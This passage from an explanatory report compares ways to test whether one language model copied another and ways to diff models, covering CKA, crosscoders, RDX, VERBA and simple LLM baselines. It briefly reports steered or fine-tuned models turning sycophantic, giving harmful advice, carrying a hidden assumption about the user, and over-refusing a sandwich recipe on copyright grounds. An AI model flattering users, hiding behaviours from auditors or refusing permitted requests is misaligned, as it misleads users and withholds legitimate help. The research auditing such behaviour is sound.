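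*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports a more specific reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. Fable 5 became public on July 1 and Kimi K3 came out on July 15, so Xian mocked the idea that Moonshot had trained a new leading model in 15 days. This is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable's text, but it doesn't rule out a last round of fine-tuning on such text, earlier access to Fable, or the use of older Claude models.

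Shen also quotes experts who objected that officials had given no justification for the claim and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The copyright objection concerns whether distillation is theft, not whether it happened.

### Other explanations for similarity

Even if someone showed that Kimi K3 writes very much like Claude, distillation by Moonshot would be only one possible explanation. The two developers may also have trained their models on much of the same web text. Kuditipudi and colleagues report that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and one derived from it. The earlier comparisons with Llama 2 showed the same thing.

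AI-written text on the web is harder to account for. If thousands of people post Claude's answers online and a developer trains a model on web text that includes them, the model learns from Claude even though the developer never sent Claude a request. It might introduce itself as Claude. A watermark test could correctly show that the model learned from watermarked text, but not how the developer obtained that text. The same applies if the developer distilled another company's model that had learned from Claude.

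Similar training methods can also make models alike. Two developers who both reward correct code and well-organised answers may end up with models that have similar styles and strengths. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, because programming and science skills may be easier to copy, but so could a decision to spend limited resources on commercially useful skills. CNAS concludes that the pattern isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, although it considers the other evidence sufficient for governments to act.

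Comparing several versions of the suspect model would help more than a single similarity score. If a developer's models suddenly became more like Claude after the alleged requests, but no more like GPT or Gemini, shared web data and common methods would be less convincing explanations. The comparison should concentrate on the subjects of those requests and use models from uninvolved developers as controls. Account records could then show whether the developer had obtained Claude's answers directly. The agencies advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, which could make the comparison harder because a student trained on altered answers would resemble the teacher's normal output less. Investigators would need to compare the student with the altered answers, so the company would have to keep a record of them.

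## Finding what differs instead of how much

A test for copying can establish that two models are related without showing how their behaviour differs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) contrasts model diffing with methods such as DeepXplore, DiffChaser, ModelDiff and Zest, which measure how much two models differ or find inputs on which they disagree. Model diffing looks for the specific concepts or behaviours that make up the difference, ideally including some that nobody thought to test for.

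Two pairs of models can have the same disagreement rate for different reasons. Suppose three chat models receive the same 1,000 requests. Model A answers all of them, model B refuses 40 that ask for song lyrics, and model C refuses 40 about doses of medicine. A disagrees with each of the others on 4% of the requests, but a music teacher would want to avoid B, while a nurse would want to avoid C.

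When the inputs are rows in a table, rules over the input features can describe how two models differ. For text and images, researchers have tried comparing the models' internal activations and having a language model describe the differences.

### CKA: internal activations, but still one number

Looking inside the models isn't enough by itself, because many comparisons of activations also end in a single score. A popular one is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. It works as follows:

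1. Run both models on the same n inputs and record the activations of one layer in each.
2. Put the first model's activations in a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each hidden unit. Do the same for the second model in a table Y.
3. Subtract each column's average from its entries.
4. Calculate CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

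The score is 1 if both layers arrange the inputs the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. The layers can have different widths because the formula in effect compares two n × n tables, one for each model, that contain the similarity of every pair of inputs. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the score.

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten networks with the same architecture but different initial weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. With CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for several older measures. It also gave sensible matches between layers of networks with different architectures.

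Two models can have a high CKA and still differ in an important way. Suppose the first model has one unit, with centred activations of 1 for a cat, 1 for a dog and −2 for a car. The second has two units, with activations of (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−2, 0). Only the second model distinguishes the cat from the dog, but the CKA is 36/(6·√40) ≈ 0.95 because the large difference between the animals and the car dominates the score.

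CKA values also have no intuitive interpretation, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes an experiment in which researchers altered activations to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, while hardly changing what the models did. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that uneven stretching of the distances between inputs can lower CKA even when two models rank those distances in the same order. *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* reports that widely used measures often disagree on whether networks that differ only in their initial weights learn similar representations.

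*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 such measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests check whether the scores follow differences in the models' accuracy or outputs. The other four check whether the scores reflect known differences, for example between models trained on correct and on random labels. No measure was best in every setting. CKA, for example, ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

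In one set of results, the correlation between CKA and differences in output probabilities was 0.58 for a graph network, 0.48 for a language model and 0.30 for an image classifier. The models in each comparison differed only in their random seeds, which makes strong correlations hard to obtain. Even so, CKA is a rough guide to behaviour at best. In the same results, it perfectly separated groups of image classifiers that relied on an artificial shortcut to different degrees. Someone who didn't know about the shortcut would have learned from the scores that the groups differed, but not why.

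### How a crosscoder works

Crosscoders break activations down into parts that people can name. They extend sparse autoencoders, which represent each of a model's activations as a sum of a few "features". A feature is a direction in the space of activations, and ideally it corresponds to one concept, such as legal language or hiking trails. A crosscoder learns one list of features for two models:

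1. Run both models on the same text and record their activations at matching positions.
2. Use an encoder for each model to convert its activations into strengths for the features on the common list, then average the two models' strengths.
3. Keep only the strongest features and set the rest to zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken keep an average of 200 out of 131,072 per position.
4. Rebuild each model's activation from the active features. Every feature has two "decoder vectors", one for each model, which show what it contributes to that model's activations.
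5. Adjust the encoders and decoder vectors to make the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the real ones.

After training, the lengths of a feature's two decoder vectors indicate which model uses it. The usual measure is

R = ‖d_A‖/(‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖),

where d_A and d_B are the decoder vectors for models A and B. With lengths of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.9, so the feature belongs mostly to A. A value near 0.5 means that both models use it. A language model then reads the texts that activate the feature most strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common.

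This design is poor at finding features that only one model has. Suppose there is room for one more feature. A shared feature that would reduce each model's error by 3 lowers the total error by 6, so training selects it over an exclusive feature that would reduce one model's error by 5. The most one-sided features are also partly connected to both models. In a standard crosscoder for a Llama and a Qwen model, the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average R of only 0.89.

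### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated-feature crosscoder avoids this competition by dividing the list in advance. In their main experiments, 5% of the features belong only to model A, 5% only to model B, and both models share the remaining 90%. An exclusive feature has no decoder vector for the other model, so it can't help to rebuild that model's activations. For each pair of activations x_A and x_B, the loss is

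‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + 0.03·L_aux,

where x̂_A is the sum of A's own features and the shared ones, and x̂_B is the equivalent for B. The last term encourages the crosscoder to use features that have stopped activating.

The first test used artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which were present in only one of the two simulated models. The new design recovered more of these exclusive concepts than two other crosscoders, especially when the list was too short to hold every concept. It also usually produced more false positives, mainly by treating shared concepts as exclusive.

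With real language models, the crosscoder also has to handle different tokenizers. Suppose one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9". The matching procedure compares the text of the current tokens, and if they differ, it adds the next token on whichever side has the shorter text. Here it adds "9" to "198". Both sides then contain "1989", so it pairs the activation at "1989" in the first model with the activation at "9" in the second. Using the last token makes sense because its activation can reflect the tokens before it. The procedure handled about 99% of 1,000 sample texts, and most failures involved chat transcripts with unusual characters.

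Jiralerspong and Bricken trained each crosscoder on 100 million of these activation pairs, half from web pages and half from chats. Collecting the activations took about a day on three GPUs, and training took another day on one. Describing the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1.

Comparing features makes sense only if the shared features correspond in the two models. To check this, the researchers took a direction in Llama's activations that makes it sycophantic, found the ten shared features most similar to it, and combined those features' Qwen vectors. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter the user in much the same way. This is good evidence that the shared features correspond, because the original direction wasn't a crosscoder feature (its highest cosine similarity to any feature was 0.38).

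### What the two comparisons found

Jiralerspong and Bricken first compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B. Qwen had an exclusive feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. They tested it by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's vector to the model's activations while it writes. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced something like propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Qwen also had narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to poorer countries. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim that the United States is superior.

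They then steered each of the two main features at many strengths on 30 prompts and had Claude rate the answers. Each feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other.

The second comparison was between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, whose layers are 2,880 units wide, and a small DeepSeek model, whose layers are 4,096 units wide. One feature exclusive to GPT-OSS controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the protected work. Another feature made GPT-OSS say that it was ChatGPT.

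The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can reveal something unexpected. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political differences, but they didn't know about the copyright one. They also describe a CCP feature in the DeepSeek model as a replication, but it isn't an independent one. DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3 8B, so the feature may come from there.

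### What makes a feature exclusive

A crosscoder can put a feature in one model's exclusive group by mistake, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score that doesn't rely on the crosscoder's own matching:

1. Train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's.
2. Use the map to translate the feature's vector.
3. Steer the first model with the original vector and the second with the translation.
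4. Have Claude rate how similar the effects are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).
5. Subtract the rating from 6.

The political features and the three main features from the second comparison all received the highest score, 5. Exclusive features from the dedicated design received that score more often than those from the standard crosscoder.

However, a failed translation also scores 5. In one of the paper's examples, strengthening a Llama feature for floating islands made Llama write about island resorts, while the translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases like "the user is the user". Claude rated the effects as completely different. This shows that the linear map didn't find a matching direction in Qwen, but Qwen can presumably write about floating islands too. Other features with the highest score concern hiking trails, building materials and the web framework Django.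 The steering results have a similar weakness. An exclusive feature has no vector of its own in the other model, so its vector has to be translated, and its lack of effect there could also come from a poor translation.

Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction for CCP alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, not that Llama lacks the concept.

### Thousands of features, few findings

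Most exclusive features don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. In the first comparison, each model had 6,553 of them. Removing those that never activated or had no clear description left 5,129 for Qwen and 4,133 for Llama. The paper presents five of these 9,262 features as its main findings.

Nobody checked all the other features by hand, but Claude flagged 251 Qwen features and 351 Llama features as important. Most of these concerned general safety topics such as violence, hacking or sexual content. Many topics appeared in both models' exclusive groups, although a concept that both models have should be among the shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the two models may implement the same safety behaviour in different ways. Claude's instructions were largely a list of familiar concerns, from prejudice to medical misinformation, so it could easily miss a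 new kind of difference that looked harmless.

Some findings also depend on the training run. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained three dedicated-feature crosscoders with 5% exclusive features per model, one with 3% and one with 1%:

| Feature | Model | Found by the standard crosscoder? | Dedicated-feature runs that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Qwen | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | No | 4 of 5 |
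| Chinese lending | Qwen | No | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | Qwen | No | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | Qwen | No | 2 of 5 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | Qwen | No | 1 of 5 |
| Native American history | Llama | No | 1 of 5 |

Even the first row depends on a loose definition of "the same feature". In one run, the feature responded to texts about Chinese human rights issues and dissidents, while in another it responded to authoritarian governments in general. The standard crosscoder's version ranked 1,898th by relative vector length, so someone who examined the most one-sided features first would probably never have reached it.

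Repeating the training would reduce the number of misses. If each run has a two-in-three chance of finding a feature, three independent runs will all miss it only about 4% of the time. But repetition won't reveal differences that the crosscoder doesn't capture. The crosscoder accounts for about 82% of the variation in the activations, which come from a single layer in the middle of each model.

### Showing differences as groups of images

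A description of a feature can be wrong or too vague. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, instead show people groups of images that one model treats as similar and the other doesn't. Their method, RDX, requires no training:

1. For each image, rank all the others by their distance from it in model A's activations, and again in model B's.
2. For each pair of images, subtract B's rank from A's and divide by the smaller of the two.
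3. Group images that are close together in A but far apart in B.
4. Display 9 to 25 images from each group.
5. Repeat with the models' roles reversed.

The division makes close neighbours count for more. If two images have rank 1 in A and rank 101 in B, the result is −100. If the ranks are 500 and 600, the difference is the same but the result is only −0.2. Another function limits extreme values. Because RDX uses ranks, it isn't affected by the uneven stretching of distances that can lower CKA.

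Kondapaneni and colleagues trained a small network to recognise the handwritten digits 3, 5 and 8, then compared an early version (94% accurate) with the final one (98% accurate). A standard method that extracts concepts from each model separately produced nearly the same images for both, because it displayed the clearest examples of each concept. Their method, RDX, found groups of digits that the early version placed close together and the final version separated.

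Two models may also arrange images differently only because one arrangement is a linear transformation of the other. RDX can remove such differences by first transforming one model's activations to maximise their CKA with the other's. CKA can't describe a difference itself, but it is useful for this alignment.

To evaluate a group, Kondapaneni and colleagues calculate the share of its image pairs that are closer together in one model than in the other. RDX has an advantage on this measure because it searches for such pairs. A high value confirms that the models arrange these images differently, but a person still has to work out what the images have in common, and may get it wrong.

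### Stating differences in prose

*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) uses a language model to explain how two classifiers differ. The language model receives rows of a table, such as patients' ages and glucose levels, along with both classifiers' predictions, and describes where the predictions differ and over which ranges of values.

They check the result by giving a second language model the description, new rows and one classifier's predictions, and asking it to predict the other classifier's answers. An accurate and specific description should improve those predictions. This check is useful for any explanation of this kind.

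Overall accuracy can mislead here, as it can for rules that predict conflicts. Doda and colleagues report up to 80% accuracy for decision trees that disagree on 20–25% of the inputs, but always predicting agreement would already give 75–80%. Accuracy rose to 90%, clearly above that baseline, when the description could also use the trees' structure.

They therefore also report accuracy separately for inputs on which the classifiers agree and disagree. For one group of logistic regressions, the figures were 83% and 64%. Suppose the two classifiers choose between two classes and disagree on 225 of 1,000 inputs. The second language model would correctly predict 144 of the disagreements, but would also predict about 132 that don't exist. About 52% of its predicted disagreements would be real, more than twice the 22.5% that random selection would achieve, so the description is informative but far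 from complete.

VERBA needs only inputs and outputs, so it could compare models with any two architectures. But Doda and colleagues tested it only on pairs of small models of the same type: logistic regressions, decision trees and networks with one hidden layer.

### Is a crosscoder better than simply asking?

For chat models, the obvious alternative to a crosscoder is to show both models' answers to a language model and ask what differs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a version of this:

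1. Collect both models' answers to 1,000 real user requests.
2. Have a language model list the differences between each pair of answers.
3. Group similar differences and summarise each group in one sentence, such as "model A gives shorter answers".
4. Check each sentence on 500 new requests.

They compared this with a method in which another language model reads the models' answers and a sparse autoencoder finds features that one model's answers activate more often. The autoencoder analyses the activations of the model reading the answers, not those of the models being compared, so the experiment doesn't directly test crosscoders, but it does provide a baseline for them to beat.

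Each sentence is scored on two measures. Frequency is how often the behaviour it describes appeared, and accuracy is how often the behaviour, when it appeared, was stronger in the predicted model. The two are kept separate because a combined score can hide the same kind of information that a distance hides. An earlier score, for example, multiplies frequency by (2 × accuracy − 1). It gives 0.1 both to a behaviour that appears in 10% of cases and is always stronger in the predicted model, and to one that appears in every case but is stronger in the predicted model only 55% of the time.

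The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, but the simple one described behaviour more generally. In a comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it reported that the newer one used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method reported more "pipe" and hyphen characters, the symbols that make up a table. Both were right, as the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. In another test, both methods detected that fine-tuning had made a Qwen model give harmful advice, but only the simple one detected that the model's average answer had also shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

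Kempf and colleagues tested both methods on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is female, and both failed. The assumption almost never showed in the model's answers to the 1,000 requests, so there was little for either method to find. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could have revealed the assumption, but they didn't test this.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares a crosscoder with a language-model agent that repeatedly questions the model and examines its activations. The two were about equally good at identifying what narrow fine-tuning had changed. But the agent could look inside the model, and each pair of models had the same architecture. A direct test would run a crosscoder and the simple method on two models that have different architectures and differences known only to the testers, then count how many of those differences each method finds.

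Until someone runs such a test, comparing outputs is a sensible first step, because it takes less work and can be done with models available only through an API. A crosscoder is most likely to be worth the extra effort for behaviour that ordinary requests rarely trigger. If only one request in 1,000 asks for copyrighted text, a sample of 1,000 would contain about one of the refusals that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in GPT-OSS.

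### Different goals, different errors

A good test for copying can be useless for describing differences, and the reverse is also true:

| | Testing for copying | Model diffing |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Copies and independent models get clearly different scores | Someone learns of a specific, real difference |
| Cost of a miss | A copy goes undetected | A harmful behaviour goes unnoticed |
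| Cost of a false alarm | An innocent developer faces an accusation | Someone spends time checking a difference that doesn't matter or doesn't exist |
| Access needed | Often only queries to the suspect | Activations for crosscoders and RDX; only outputs for VERBA and the simple method |
| How to check a result | Known copies and independent models | New inputs, steering and repeated training runs |

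Jiralerspong and Bricken accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses because later checks can remove false alarms but can't recover a difference that was never listed. This is reasonable for a safety review, but spending five minutes on each of the 9,262 features would take about 770 hours. If reviewers can examine only a few hundred, a long list of doubtful features can cause them to miss the important ones.

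### Measuring how much an explanation accounts for

The two kinds of method work well together. A search for disagreements can supply cases to explain, and a disagreement rate can show how much of the difference an explanation covers.

Suppose a search finds 500 requests that one chat model answers and another refuses. A language model reads them and proposes that the second model refuses to provide song lyrics. The investigator then draws 2,000 new requests at random from ordinary use, since unusual requests may be overrepresented among the 500. Of the new requests, 100 ask for lyrics, and the models disagree on 60 of them. They also disagree on 20 of the other 1,900. The models therefore disagree on 80 of the 2,000 requests, or 4%, and requests for lyrics account for three quarters of those disagreements. Lyrics don't explain the other 20, so the investigator can repeat the process on them.

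The measure of disagreement affects what such a search finds. Kempf and colleagues also looked for the tokens on which two models' probabilities differed most, and found mostly differences in formatting. Comparing a broader decision, such as whether to answer or refuse, is more likely to reveal differences that matter to users.

If the second model's weights are available, steering can test whether a particular feature causes the refusals. Weakening the right feature should reduce the conflicts over lyrics, perhaps from 60 to 10, and leave the other 20 about the same. If the other conflicts change just as much, the feature probably affects something broader than lyrics. The measure also has to match the proposed difference. Weakening the copyright feature in GPT-OSS stopped its refusals but often led to invented text, so the two models would look more similar by a count of refusals even if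 their answers still had little in common.
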